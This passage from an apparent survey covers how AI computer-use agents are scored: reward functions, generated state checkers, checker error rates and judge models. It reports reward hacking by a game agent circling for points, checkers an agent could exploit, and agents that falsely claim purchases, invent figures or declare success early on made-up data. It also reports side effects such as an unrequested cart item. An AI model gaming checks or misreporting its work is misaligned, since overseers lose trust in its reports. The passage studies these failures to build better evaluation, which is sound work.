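The "micro" terms are the shares of common-sense (cs) and stated (hard) rules that the plan passes. Each "macro" term is 1 if the plan passes all the rules of that kind and 0 otherwise, and the last term is 1 only if it passes every rule of both kinds. A plan that passes seven of eight common-sense rules and three of four stated ones gets $0.875 + 0 + 0.75 + 0 + 0 = 1.625$ out of 5. Fixing the last common-sense error raises the score to 2.75, so the agent has a strong incentive to pass all the rules of one kind.

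On the test set, the share of a 7-billion-parameter model's plans that passed every check rose from 19.7 percent after imitation learning to 62.8 percent after training with this reward. A plain pass-or-fail reward did nearly as well, at 60.9 percent. Leading models without this training, such as Kimi-K2.5, scored below 15 percent.

*Decoupled Travel Planning with Behavior Forest* (2026) reports still higher scores without training a model for the task. Its method divides each plan into transport, lodging, meals and sights, gives each part its own constraints, and revises the parts if together they exceed a shared limit such as the budget. The plans passed every check for 91.7 percent of the 180 validation requests, a different set from the one Wu and colleagues used. On ChinaTravel, another planning test, the method succeeded on 68.8 percent of the hardest group of requests, which were written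 by people.

A system built around TravelPlanner's written constraints can now satisfy most of them. Newer tests add requirements that the traveller doesn't state. *TREK* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines 13 types of traveller, such as people with children or with a disability, and gives each type a fixed list, hidden from the agent, of facilities that the trip must include. Of the 800 requests, 267 are impossible, and the agent should refuse those for the right reason.

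The best of 15 agents, using GPT-5.6, produced a fully correct plan for 46.2 percent of the 533 solvable requests, while the median agent did so for 6.6 percent. Nearly all of the best agent's remaining difficulty was with needs the traveller had not stated. It met these in 46.3 percent of the tasks that had any, but succeeded at least 86.7 percent of the time on each of the other eight measures, which include budget and realistic travel times.

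Qi and colleagues argue that every shortfall is the agent's fault, because each task comes with a human-checked answer that gets full marks. But that answer only proves that a plan can satisfy the list, not that the list describes what such travellers want, so an agent may lose points for sensibly disagreeing with it. The researchers ran into a similar problem when they banned nineteen combinations of traveller types as incompatible. They dropped the bans after an audit found that several rested on stereotypes about age or disability.

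Other 2026 tests handle the same problem differently. *Trip+* (2026) keeps stated requirements strict and derives softer preferences from a traveller's profile, scoring each as 1, 0.5 or 0. It treats a budget as a firm limit only if the user states it in the request. *TravelEval* (2026) also measures the traveller's experience and how well a plan uses time and money. Efficient use of time is a good standard for somebody who wants to see five museums, but not for somebody who wants to lie on a beach.

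*GroupTravelBench* (2026) has several travellers with conflicting wishes. Visiting a place earns 2 points for each person who insists on it and loses 2 for each who refuses to go, while weaker preferences count for 1 point either way. The final score is the total across the group. Suppose one friend insists on an art museum and two others would mildly prefer to avoid museums. The total is $2 - 1 - 1 = 0$, the same as for not going, even though the three friends would argue about the choice. Someone had to choose the weights that make this trade-off explicit enough to calculate.

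### A score for email work

Email involves other people, who didn't give the agent its instruction and can't unread a message. *EmailBench* (Singh, Uniyal and colleagues, 2026) has 206 tasks for a fictional office worker with 65 messages, a calendar, contacts and to-do lists. Agents use 46 commands rather than the screen. The researchers score them with 258 program checks and 211 rubrics, which a judge model applies.

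| What the program checks | Number |
|---|---|
| Certain text appears in the agent's answer | 123 |
| A condition holds in the final data | 101 |
| An item exists | 32 |
| A sent message meets a requirement | 2 |

Only two checks specifically cover sent messages, although some of the general conditions may cover them too. The program checks therefore focus on things like folders, events and reported facts, which are easier to verify than whether a reply said the right thing. Forty-three tasks have no program check.

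If a task has both kinds of check, its score is the average of the program's result and the judge's. The agent passes if it scores at least 0.5 and meets every requirement marked as critical.

In one task, the agent had to create a Projects folder with three named subfolders and move messages into them by keyword. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did this with ten commands and got full marks from both the program and the judge. The instruction specifies where each message belongs, so there is little room for disagreement.

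In another task, the agent had to sort an inbox, with automated messages first, then important ones, then the remaining unread mail. It moved some messages, created duplicate folders and ran out of turns while still searching. It still passed all six program checks. The judge scored it 0, which made the average exactly 0.5, and the attempt failed only because the judge's requirement was critical. The program checks tested particular parts of the work, but none tested whether the agent had finished it.

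Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best overall, passing 33.5 percent of the tasks, although 99.7 percent of its commands ran without an error. It passed eight of nine folder tasks but only two of twelve that involved changing the calendar. All eight models in the comparison predate GPT-6 Astra, so current agents may do better.

The scores themselves may also be unreliable. In 54 of the tasks, the agents lacked a necessary tool or the right person's data. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 48.1 percent of these tasks, compared with 28.3 percent of the other 152, and all seven other models also did better on the tasks they were less equipped for. Singh and colleagues caution that the two groups differ in other ways. For example, the judge was the only scorer for 42.6 percent of the poorly equipped tasks but only 13.2 percent of the rest, so a lenient judge plausibly explains the gap. The mailbox could also mislead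 a careful agent, because a search could still show a message in its old place after the agent had moved it.

### Games with bad scores and errands with exact ones

Games don't always come with a suitable score. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which the aim is to finish quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But players earn points by hitting targets along the route, and OpenAI assumed these points would reflect how well the agent raced.

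The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It kept catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way, and it never had to finish the race. On average it scored 20 percent more than human players.

DeepMind (2020) explains the failure as a problem with intermediate rewards, which developers use to make a distant goal easier to learn. Such rewards can change which strategy is best unless they have a particular form, called *potential-based*. The reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ is then

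$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\Phi$ measures progress, for example the distance covered along the course, and $\gamma$ is the usual discount. With $\gamma = 1$, a boat that goes in a circle gains exactly as much as it loses and ends up with nothing. Points for targets don't cancel out in this way, so the agent could collect them forever.

The mistake was serious but correctable, because a race has a finishing order that the developers could have used as the measure. For the two flights, no better measure is available until somebody finds out how much the traveller's time is worth. $\Phi$ is also hard to define for an errand when what counts as finished depends on the user.

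Some errands are as easy to score as a game. "Cancel order 4471" specifies the order and the result, so a program can check that the order's status is now "cancelled" and that no other order has changed. Hu and colleagues observe more generally that software often provides fairly objective evidence, such as the contents of a form or a change in a database, as long as somebody can turn the goal into a test.

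Even cancelling an order has a single right answer only under certain conditions. On a real site, the order may have already shipped, or the seller may charge a $25 fee that the user would rather avoid. A developer can rule out both on a mock site. The task is then useful for practising the clicks, but it gives the agent no practice in deciding whether to cancel.

The contrast between games and errands is therefore a rough guide to something more specific:

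| Task | Do the words settle the result? | Is the evidence on the computer when the agent stops? |
|---|---|---|
| Win at chess | yes | yes |
| Finish a boat race first | yes | yes |
| Cancel a named order on a mock site | yes | yes |
| Sort messages into folders by keyword | nearly | yes |
| Book a flight under $400 | no | the price is, the value of the traveller's time usually isn't |
| Answer an upset customer | no | the reply is, the customer's reaction isn't |

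A task is hard to define when the right result depends on facts about the user that are missing from both the instruction and the environment, or when the evidence arrives only after the attempt is over. It is also hard when there are too many harmful side effects to list, or when the right answer can change after someone writes the check that grades it. A building game with no win condition has some of the same problems, especially if the agent is asked to build something beautiful.

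The number of steps and constraints matters much less for scoring, although it can make a task very hard to carry out. Nearly every agent failed to satisfy TravelPlanner's rules in 2024, but a program could check them, and a planner built around those rules now satisfies most of them.

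## Generating tasks together with programs that check them

An attempt to cancel a named order on a mock site can be scored exactly only because somebody wrote a program that checks the order's status afterwards. Such a program, called a *state checker*, inspects files, databases or settings at the end of an attempt and returns a reward.

A task's instruction, starting state and checker have to fit together. An instruction to move Tuesday's dentist appointment is useless if the calendar has no such appointment, and a checker that looks up the wrong appointment will score every attempt 0. Training also needs many tasks. If the main Qwen-CUA run had used only the 369 tasks that Xie and colleagues prepared for OSWorld, it would have repeated each one about 350 times. Developers therefore have AI models write most of the instructions, starting states and checkers.

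### A checker for a shopping task

*CUA-Gym* includes a task on an imitation of Shopify's site for shop owners. The shop has four products: a T-shirt from BasicWear, a mug from HomeGoods, a wallet from LeatherCo and running shoes from SportStep. The user wants the vendor of every BasicWear and HomeGoods product changed to UnifiedBrands, and the sentence "Now part of the UnifiedBrands family" added to the end of each of their descriptions. Products from other vendors must stay as they are.

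The mock site keeps its data from the start of the attempt alongside the current data. A checker for this task could compare the two like this:

```
before  = the shop's data at the start
after   = the shop's data now
targets = products in "before" from BasicWear or HomeGoods

if any target is missing from "after": return 0

passed = 0
for each target:
    if its vendor in "after" is UnifiedBrands:
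        passed = passed + 1
    if its description in "after" is the old text
       followed by the new sentence:
        passed = passed + 1

erase the targets' vendors and descriptions from both copies
erase "last viewed" times from both copies
if the two copies still differ: return 0

return passed / (2 × number of targets)
```

With two target products, there are four tests, each worth 0.25. An agent that updates only the T-shirt gets 0.5, and one that updates both products but also changes the wallet's vendor gets 0. The checker has to ignore "last viewed" times because opening a product's page changes them.

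The test for other changes can only lower the reward. Suppose the checker instead gave 0.4 for leaving the other products alone and 0.15 for each requested change. An agent that did nothing would get 0.4, more than the 0.3 for an agent that updated the T-shirt correctly and then damaged the wallet's entry. In its instructions for writing checkers, *CUA-Gym* forbids awarding points for anything already true at the start, though a checker can require it before giving any score.

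### Why the route doesn't matter

This checker uses only the shop's data, so it accepts any route to the right result. In the attempt that *CUA-Gym* prints in full, the agent took 19 turns and made several slips. It pressed Ctrl+S, which opened the browser's dialog for saving a web page, so it closed the dialog and clicked the shop's Save button. Later, a click that should have opened the mug's page did nothing, and the agent went back to the product list. It still got a reward of 1. Comparing its clicks with a reference sequence would have lowered its score, and whoever wrote the reference would have had to foresee every sensible order of steps.

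During reinforcement learning on these tasks, the agent also began to issue several actions per turn, such as typing text and pressing Enter. This shortened its attempts by 33 to 45 percent with no loss of performance. The agent received no direct reward for doing this, though attempts that ran out of turns tended to score lower.

The same checkers also work for agents that don't use the screen. Wei, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *OpenComputer*, tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 343 desktop tasks. It completed 73.0 percent through the screen, at 622 seconds per task, and 67.2 percent by typing commands, at 141 seconds per task.

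A drawback of checking only the final state is that it misses what happened on the way. If the agent had set every price in the shop to zero and then restored them all, it would still have passed the check. That does no harm on a mock site, but in a real shop somebody might have placed an order in between. *CUA-Gym* acknowledges that its rewards can't distinguish a clean edit from a destructive sequence that ends in the same state.

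### A checker written without seeing the answer's construction

*CUA-Gym* produces its tasks with two AI agents, the Generator and the Discriminator, and a third program that coordinates them:

1. A model writes an instruction and a longer description of what must exist at the start and what the correct result is.
2. The Generator writes two scripts and runs them on separate virtual machines. One creates the starting state and the other creates the finished state.
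3. The Discriminator reads the instruction and description, inspects both machines, and writes the checker.
4. The system runs the checker on both machines. It must return 0 for the starting state and 1 for the finished one.
5. If something is wrong, the Discriminator explains what failed and the Generator revises its scripts. After five unsuccessful rounds, the system drops the task.

In one task, the agent has to save an optimistic and a pessimistic budget in a workbook. The Generator's first finished version had the pessimistic numbers in both places, so the checker returned 0.65 instead of 1. The Discriminator pointed out the duplicate values, and the second round passed.

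The Discriminator can't read the Generator's scripts or working folder. *CUA-Gym* calls this the *information barrier*. An agent that has just built a spreadsheet tends to write a checker that repeats the steps it took, instead of testing what the user asked for. In early prototypes, when the Discriminator could read the scripts, it wrote checkers that declared a chart correct without examining it, or gave points just because a file existed. The system now also scans every checker for six such patterns.

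The barrier is sensible, but nobody has measured how much it contributes. The published experiments never remove it, and the scan for forbidden patterns catches the same examples. The barrier also can't prevent errors that come from the description both agents work from. If that description doesn't match the instruction, the finished state can pass the checker even though both are wrong.

A larger gap is that the agreement test covers only two states, untouched and perfect, while many attempts end in between. One of the sample tasks asks for a formula that uses the spreadsheet function TEXT to pad employee IDs with zeros to five digits. The expected formula for the first ID is `=TEXT(A2,"00000")`, and the checker searches each formula for five zeros in a row. A formula with six zeros also contains five in a row, so an agent that produced six-digit IDs would get full marks. An agent that wrote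 the right formulas and then erased the original IDs would also get full marks, since the checker never tests that column. But `=TEXT(A2,REPT("0",5))`, which gives the correct result, would score only 0.3.

That task had also passed all the later filtering. After the two agents agree, models from several families vote on whether each task is clear, feasible and properly scored, which removed about 3,100 tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then attempts the remaining tasks, and the system compares the checker's score with a judge model's verdict. This stage removed another 1,278. Together the two stages rejected about 12 percent of tasks. The second stage also drops tasks that Sonnet never solves, some of which may be difficult rather than faulty.

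Generating tasks this way is cheap compared with writing them by hand, which takes hours of expert work per task. *CUA-Gym* puts the cost at about $0.43 per accepted task, with $0.11 for the models and $0.32 for the virtual machines. The true cost is probably higher, because the model figure assumes 10,000 input tokens per task, and Sonnet's trial attempts, with a screenshot at every step, would use far more than that.

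### What training on these tasks added

The paper reports 32,112 finished tasks, while the *CUA-Gym* project page gives 32,122. They cover 110 environments, of which 16 are desktop applications and 94 are mock sites. Although most of the environments are mock sites, only about 14 percent of the tasks involve one. Spreadsheets, documents and presentations make up 57 percent of the tasks.

The team trained two Qwen3.5 models on 10,858 of the tasks, first having them imitate 3,578 successful attempts by Sonnet. The table gives success rates in percent.

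| Model | OSWorld-Verified, before | After | WebArena, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 billion parameters | 54.5 | 62.1 | 40.8 | 44.5 |
| 397 billion parameters | 62.2 | 72.6 | 54.0 | 56.0 |

The smaller model's improvement seems to have come from reinforcement learning, because after the imitation stage it scored about 53 percent, slightly below where it began. In most of the earlier comparisons, imitation contributed more. The partial credit in these checkers may have helped, as may the team's choice not to divide the advantages by the spread of scores.

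OSWorld-Verified favors models trained on *CUA-Gym* more than WebArena does, because *CUA-Gym* uses OSWorld's task format and its desktop tasks involve much of the same software. The gains on WebArena, whose sites were not in the training set, were 3.7 and 2.0 points. The largest runs were each done only once, so it is unknown how much their results vary by chance.

Two further experiments varied the data. The first ran reinforcement learning on 1,400, 3,000 and 12,000 tasks, and the largest set gave the best results throughout, with no sign of levelling off. The second trained the smaller model by imitation alone, because repeating reinforcement learning for each mix of environments would have taken too many resources. Increasing the number of environments from 10 to 80 while keeping the number of demonstrations at 3,000 helped a little, and then doubling the demonstrations to 6,000 helped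 considerably more.

*CUA-Gym* concludes that a wider range of environments brings gains that extra demonstrations can't replace. Its experiment doesn't establish this, because no run used 6,000 demonstrations in only 10 environments. Microsoft's results with its twelve practice sites, described earlier, support the claim better, because Microsoft tested the effect of more attempts in the same environments.

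### More software and longer workflows

Sixteen desktop applications are a small part of the software people use at work, and Aggarwal, Neubig and Welleck (2026) wanted to cover much more of it in *Gym-Anything*. They estimated how much of the American economy depends on each of about 16,600 programs. They found that about 3,400 could run in a sandbox without a paid licence or special hardware, and built environments for 200, including medical imaging, astronomy and accounting software.

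A coding agent installs each program, finds realistic data for it and takes screenshots as evidence that the program works. Working alone, this agent often declared success too early, when it had used made-up data or left the program on its set-up screen. So a separate agent checks the screenshots and logs against a checklist and reports problems to the coding agent. The coding agent also writes down what it learned, and later environments take less time to build.

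An expensive model writes and tries out about five tasks for each program, and a cheaper model uses them as examples to write many more, for a total of more than 10,000. The audit evidently misses some faults, such as the set-up failures the Qwen team ran into.

Aggarwal and colleagues achieved this breadth partly by using a judge model instead of state checkers. The judge scores attempts using a checklist and hidden facts from the set-up, such as the true position of a tumour in a scan. Writing reliable checkers for 200 programs, each with its own file formats and databases, would have taken much more work.

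*Qwen-CUA* builds on *CUA-Gym*'s method for tasks and *Gym-Anything*'s method for software, combining them to assemble about 40,000 tasks that a program can check. Some are long workflows across several applications, which are hard to produce all at once. If a workflow has five parts, each with a 95 percent chance of being set up and checked correctly, all five will be correct only 77 percent of the time.

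The team's solution is *phase-state chaining*. In an expense claim, for example, the agent must collect receipts from email, enter them in a spreadsheet and submit a form. The first phase ends when the right receipts are in a folder, and a checker tests for exactly that. Once someone has confirmed that the phase works, the system saves the computer's state and uses it as the starting state for the spreadsheet phase. Each phase gets its own check before the next one builds on it, so a failure in the first can't mask an error in the second.

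The saved states are tidier than those an agent would produce itself. An agent that reaches the spreadsheet on its own may have misnamed a receipt or left six windows open, so the Qwen team also has the agent do the whole chain.

Developers can buy environments as well as build them. Cua, one supplier, advertises more than 4,000 environments and 400,000 tasks for Linux, Windows and macOS, over ten times as many tasks as *Qwen-CUA* reports. The total includes generated variations of the same starting states, so the number of distinct tasks may be much smaller. Cua shares task specifications when it discusses a customer's needs, but the public totals don't show how often the scores are right, which matters more to a buyer than a tenfold difference in the number of tasks.

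### How often checkers are wrong

OSWorld's developers spent more than 400 hours checking their 369 tasks before releasing them in 2024. Over the next 15 months, users including OpenAI, Anthropic and Moonshot AI reported about 300 problems. According to XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025), a team of about ten people needed roughly two months to work through them.

Many of the problems came from live websites that had changed their layout or started blocking automated visitors. Others were correct work that the checkers marked wrong:

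- One task asked for double spacing in the first two paragraphs of a document. An agent could reasonably change the blank line between them or leave it alone, but the checker accepted only one of these.
- Some checkers rejected spreadsheet formulas that gave the same result as the expected one.
- The developers had marked changing the background of the code editor VS Code as impossible, and an agent then did it with an extension.
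- A request for a purple background didn't say which purple.

Some of the 300 reports were about slow or unreliable machines, and several could concern the same task, so they don't show that most of the 369 tasks were faulty. If all ten people worked full time, the repair took 20 person-months. Checking *CUA-Gym*'s 32,112 tasks at that rate would take about 145 person-years.

Most of the fixes made the checkers more tolerant. They now accept a range of colours, ignore currency signs that don't affect a cell's value and give credit for nearly identical documents. Each change prevents some false negatives, but too much tolerance creates false positives. A checker that allows for small differences between documents may also pass one with a wrong digit in the total.

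Wei and colleagues report error rates. They had an AI agent write and test inspection commands for each of 33 desktop applications. These commands can read things like a browser's bookmarks or the contents of a document. The final collection has 1,000 tasks with an average of 6.9 checks each, and the reward is the share of checks that pass.

To find errors that the ordinary tests missed, they had a strong agent attempt simple tasks and saved each final state. The checker and a model that had read the whole attempt judged each requirement separately. When the two disagreed, the system worked out whether the agent or the checker was at fault. It could revise the checker, but not the task or the saved state, and it ran the revised checker on the same state to see whether the problem was fixed. It also recorded the mistake so that later checkers for that application could avoid it.

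The two verdicts differed in 159 of 450 attempts, and the checker was wrong in 76 of these. About one checker in six was therefore wrong, even though the tasks were easy and the commands had already passed their tests. The system repaired 68 of the 76 within three rounds. On a separate set of 120 tasks, agreement between the checkers and human annotators rose from 85.2 to 94.1 percent.

The repair method only finds errors that make the checker and the model disagree, so it misses any mistake they share. The model is also the less accurate of the two. On the 120 tasks, a model judge agreed with the annotators 95 times, and the repaired checkers agreed with them 113 times. Still, repair raised the checkers' agreement with people by nearly nine points, so the model's criticisms must have been right much more often than wrong.

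Even the repaired checkers disagreed with people on 7 of the 120 tasks, or about 6 percent. Training on the same task many times doesn't average such errors out, because the same checker scores every attempt. If it rejects a valid formula, it does so in all 16 attempts of a group, and the agent learns to avoid that formula. If it accepts six zeros instead of five, the agent can learn to exploit that.

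### What the filters leave out

The easiest way to make checkers more reliable is to avoid tasks that are hard to check. *CUA-Gym* instructs the model that writes its tasks not to produce requests like "Format the spreadsheet nicely", which is too vague, or "Create a presentation about climate change", which has no single right answer. The voting models then reject or rewrite most of the ambiguous tasks that remain. *Qwen-CUA* also removes ambiguous tasks after reviewing reference results and trial attempts. Wei and colleagues left out 17 tasks that a program couldn't fully check, such as diagram tasks in which an arrow had to connect two particular boxes.

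These decisions make the rewards more accurate but remove many of the requests that the previous section described as hardest to define. The remaining instructions are much more explicit than what people usually type. Half of those in *CUA-Gym* are longer than 40 words and only a tenth are shorter than about 17, while "Find me a flight under $400" has six. Only 384 of the 32,112 tasks (1.2 percent) are in the e-commerce category, and travel has no category, although the mock sites include imitations of Expedia and Booking.com.

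An agent trained this way gets plenty of practice following detailed instructions but almost none noticing when an instruction is incomplete. *CUA-Gym*'s agent can ask the user questions, but the team allowed this action only during evaluation, not during reinforcement learning.

Clear tasks still teach skills that agents need for vague ones. An agent must be able to search for flights, compare them and fill in a booking form before its choice of flight matters. Some ambiguity is also harmless. One OSWorld task is to join two data files, and the instructions don't specify what to do with the second file's header row. XLANG Lab gave full marks for any sensible treatment. That works if the user wouldn't mind either result, which isn't true of the student and the consultant with their two flights.

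*Qwen-CUA* handles that kind of case with deliberately incomplete requests. The task's author gives the missing facts to a *user simulator*, a model that plays the user and answers only when the agent asks. Suppose the instruction is "Move my meeting with Dana to a better time", and the missing fact is that the user is free only on Thursday after two. The checker can then test whether the meeting was moved to that time as strictly as it would test a cancelled order. The agent gets no reward for asking itself, so a question helps only if the agent uses the answer to get the calendar right.

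This brings incomplete requests back into training without making the reward less exact. It requires the task's author to know in advance which fact is missing and what the answer is. That works for a meeting time or a spending limit, but not for the presentation about climate change, where the user may not know what they want until they see the slides.

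## Using a model as the judge of success

A state checker works only if it can read the relevant data and someone can describe the result in advance. Live websites keep that data private, and a request such as "find a few good hotels near the conference" has too many acceptable answers to list. In these cases developers usually use a *judge model*, an AI model that reads the record of an attempt and labels it a success or failure. Some developers use one mainly to save work, as Aggarwal and colleagues did for their 200 programs.

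A judge model can accept answers that a rigid rule would reject. In *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) describe an agent that was asked which national park is closest to the largest city in Maine. The agent correctly named Acadia National Park in a full sentence, but the program checking the answer accepted only the bare name.

Judge models are also easy to mislead. In another example, a user asked an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a character on the box. The agent put the cereal in the cart, announced that it had found the right product and stopped without buying it. The judge passed the attempt, explaining that the agent had purchased the cereal.

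### What the judge receives

*WebVoyager* (2024) introduced an early judge of this kind along with its tasks on live sites. GPT-4V received the task, the agent's final answer and the last few screenshots, and judged whether the agent had succeeded. On 300 tasks, its verdicts matched human judgments 85.3 percent of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another.

The agent's final answer can mislead this judge, because the agent may claim things that never happened. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, found that such claims often led the judge to pass failed attempts. Long attempts are also hard to judge. OpenAI's Operator often produced more than 100 screenshots per task, which is too many for a model to examine well at once, but the last few may not show whether the agent set the right filter earlier.

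WebJudge works in three steps. A model first lists the key points of the task, such as a restaurant's location and rating. It then describes each screenshot, rates its relevance from 1 to 5 and keeps the highest-rated ones. Finally, it decides whether the agent succeeded, using the key points, the chosen screenshots and the list of actions, but not the agent's final answer. When both judges used o4-mini, WebJudge agreed with people on 85.7 percent of attempts, while WebVoyager's judge agreed with them on 78.7 percent.

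Leaving out the agent's answer causes errors too, because a judge that sees only the screenshots will miss the failure when an agent opens the right page but reports the wrong price or nothing at all. The Universal Verifier, which Rosset and colleagues built at Microsoft Research, therefore includes the answer but checks it against the screenshots.

| Judge | Screenshots | Actions | Final answer | Criteria |
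|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge | all, or the last 30 if there are more | no | yes | none |
| WebJudge | those most relevant to the task | yes | no | key points, without scores |
| Universal Verifier | those most relevant to each criterion | yes | yes | rubric with points |

### The Universal Verifier step by step

The verifier splits one large judgment into many small ones:

1. A model reads only the task and writes a *rubric*, a list of criteria that each carry a maximum number of points.
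2. It scores the rubric once from the agent's text and actions, without any screenshots.
3. It rates every screenshot for its relevance to every criterion, picks the best few for each criterion and notes what they show.
4. It drops criteria that turned out not to apply and corrects assumptions that the screenshots contradict.
5. It scores the rubric again with the screenshots, which take precedence over the agent's claims.
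6. It searches the attempt for side effects, meaning changes that the user didn't ask for.
7. It decides whether the task succeeded, then classifies any errors and locates the steps where they happened.

The rubric is written before the attempt because, in early versions, a single model call wrote and scored the rubric, and the model tended to write criteria that the agent had already met.

Rubrics can also require more than the task does. One task was to find a live music event on Eventbrite and songs by its performers on Spotify. An early rubric included points for ticket information and web links, which nobody had requested, and the agent failed with 5 points out of 9. The same attempt passed with 5 out of 6 under a rubric limited to the request.

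Another fault was penalizing one mistake several times. In one task, an agent had to find who had the longest last name among the members of two boy bands and report that person's net worth. It chose Timberlake over Kirkpatrick, which is one letter longer. The improved verifier takes off points for the wrong name but not for the net worth, because the agent correctly looked up the net worth of the person it had chosen. Rosset and colleagues credit better rubrics with roughly half of the verifier's improvement during development.

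Comparing the scores from steps 2 and 5 helps expose invented facts. In one attempt, an agent reported that an image-captioning model had improved a standard score by 6.2 percent, but the figure on the page it had opened was 2.8 percent. The search for side effects revealed that an agent had put a coolant sensor in the shopping cart when its task was only to compare delivery options.

This method takes a lot of computation. Judging an attempt with 47 screenshots and three criteria took 65 model calls, while WebVoyager's judge uses one. Most of the 65 calls can run at the same time, and a smaller model can rate the screenshots.

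### Separate scores for process and outcome

Suppose an agent finds the right product, but the shop requires a login to add anything to the cart, and the user hasn't supplied a password. The agent reports the problem and stops. A single score would either penalize the agent, though it did nothing wrong, or record a success, though the user didn't get the product.

The verifier therefore returns two results. The *outcome* is a plain success or failure. The *process score* measures how well the agent worked under the circumstances:

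$$r_{\text{proc}} = \frac{\sum_{i \in \mathcal{A}} e_i}{\sum_{i \in \mathcal{A}} m_i}.$$

$\mathcal{A}$ is the set of criteria that apply, $m_i$ is the maximum number of points for criterion $i$, and $e_i$ is the number the agent earned.

One of the team's test tasks was to find the best men's face wash according to GQ or Men's Health and buy it on Amazon. The verifier wrote three criteria for it. The point values here are only for illustration:

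| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Identify the face wash that one of the magazines ranks best | 4 |
| Find that face wash on Amazon | 2 |
| Take the purchase up to the last step before committing the user, and no further | 4 |

Four possible attempts would then score as follows:

| Attempt | Points | Process score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right product, stops before committing the user | 10 of 10 | 1.00 | success |
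| Right product, reports a login wall and stops | 10 of 10 | 1.00 | failure |
| Wrong product, otherwise handled properly | 6 of 10 | 0.60 | failure |
| Right product, plus a subscription nobody requested | 10 of 12 | 0.83 | failure |

In the last row, the verifier added a two-point criterion for the side effect, and the agent earned neither point. Rosset and colleagues count a process score of at least 0.8 as a pass, so this attempt would pass on process even though the user now has an unwanted subscription. The process score helps diagnose an agent, but using it in place of the outcome would be risky.

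Criteria that don't apply are left out of both the points earned and the points possible. One user asked what a window seat would cost on direct AirAsia flights between Singapore and Langkawi on certain dates. The agent earned 9 of 9 points for searching and finding flights but only 1 of 4 for the seat price, so it scored 10/13, or 0.77. If there had been no flights, the seat criterion would not have applied and the same work would have scored 9/9.

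Process and outcome scores can differ widely. On the web tasks in WebTailBench, an agent using GPT-5 passed 63.5 percent when judged on process and 39.9 percent when judged on outcome. The gap should be smaller in a sandbox, where developers can remove login walls.

### How well the judges agree with people

To test the verifier, Rosset and colleagues assembled CUAVerifierBench, a set of 246 attempts by Fara-7B, a small Microsoft web agent. Microsoft annotators labelled 140 attempts. At least two annotators working for the browser company Browserbase labelled each of the other 106.

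Plain agreement can be misleading when most attempts fail. The published error rates imply that Fara-7B succeeded on only about 17 percent of the outside set, so a judge that always answered "failure" would agree with people 83 percent of the time. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each side answers "success". Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the judge that always answers "failure". On the outside set, the Universal Verifier agreed with people 88 percent of the time. Chance agreement was about 71 percent, which gives $\kappa = 0.17/0.29 \approx 0.59$.

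The next table gives the outcome results, with the in-house figure first and the outside figure second. A *false positive* is a failed attempt that the judge passes.

| Judge and model | False positive rate | Successes missed | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge, GPT-4o | 45%, 60% | 24%, 12% | 0.31, 0.13 |
| WebVoyager's judge, GPT-5.2 | 10%, 28% | 44%, 18% | 0.43, 0.36 |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22%, 40% | 33%, 12% | 0.44, 0.26 |
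| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7%, 26% | 57%, 29% | 0.33, 0.31 |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1%, 8% | 32%, 31% | 0.64, 0.58 |

Rosset and colleagues summarize the verifier's false positive rate as near zero, against at least 45 percent for WebVoyager's judge and 22 percent for WebJudge. They attribute the improvement to the verifier's design. The kappa results support this, since the verifier clearly beats both older judges even when all three use GPT-5.2. The explanation is less convincing for false positives, because switching WebVoyager's judge to GPT-5.2 cut its in-house rate from 45 to 10 percent, although it then missed many more real successes.

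The 1 percent figure is also too optimistic, because the verifier's designer had refined the verifier on those same 140 attempts. The 8 percent from the outside set is a better guide, but it understates how often a pass is wrong. About 18 of the 106 outside attempts succeeded and 88 failed. At the published rates, the verifier would pass about 12 of the successes and 7 of the failures, so more than a third of its passes would be wrong.

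The annotators who provided the outside labels first judged each attempt on their own, then read the verifier's verdict and reasoning and could change their minds. After this step, the verifier's kappa with the annotators rose from 0.39 to 0.63, while the annotators' kappa with each other fell from 0.57 to 0.53. The table uses the later labels. So the claim that the verifier agrees with people as well as they agree with each other holds only for people who have read its reasoning.

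The annotators had good reasons for some of their changes. Of the 34 outcome judgments that changed, 31 went from success to failure. In one case, an annotator had given an agent credit for setting all the right filters to find the cheapest certified used Porsche 911, but the verifier flagged a cheaper car still visible in the results. Even so, labels that the verifier influenced will naturally favour it over the other two judges.

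A judge's accuracy also varies a lot between tests. WebJudge with o4-mini agreed with people 85.7 percent of the time in the original study by Xue and colleagues but only 64 percent on the outside set. Both used tasks from the same benchmark, but the outside set had different agents and probably stricter labels.

### An automated judge designer

Rosset and colleagues also tested whether an AI system could design the verifier. The human expert had run 32 experiments over three weeks and reached a kappa of about 0.7 on the in-house set. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, started with the general design principles and the existing program, with all 2,000 lines of prompts removed. It reached a kappa of about 0.55 in about a day. The researchers describe this as 70 percent of the expert's quality in 5 percent of the time, although 0.55 is nearer 80 percent of 0.7.

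The automated researcher mostly made small fixes, such as tightening the wording after a particular failure. The expert's largest gains came from more general ideas, such as having the verifier separate trivial faults from critical ones.

Starting from the expert's finished prompts, the automated researcher beat the expert's best score. But kappa varied between 0.64 and 0.71 even when nothing had changed, which weakens this evidence. A repeat run suggested that the automated researcher's most successful change had scored well partly by luck.

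### What has improved since 2025

*AgentRewardBench* contains 1,302 attempts by four models on five sets of web tasks. Six experts labelled each attempt for success, side effects and pointless repetition. Lù and colleagues tested 12 judges and compared them by *precision*, the share of attempts marked successful that really were. None reached 70 percent. The benchmarks' own checking programs reached 83.8 percent but recognised only 55.9 percent of the real successes. The judges were far worse at detecting side effects. When one based on GPT-4o mini reported a side effect, it was right only about 7 percent of the time.

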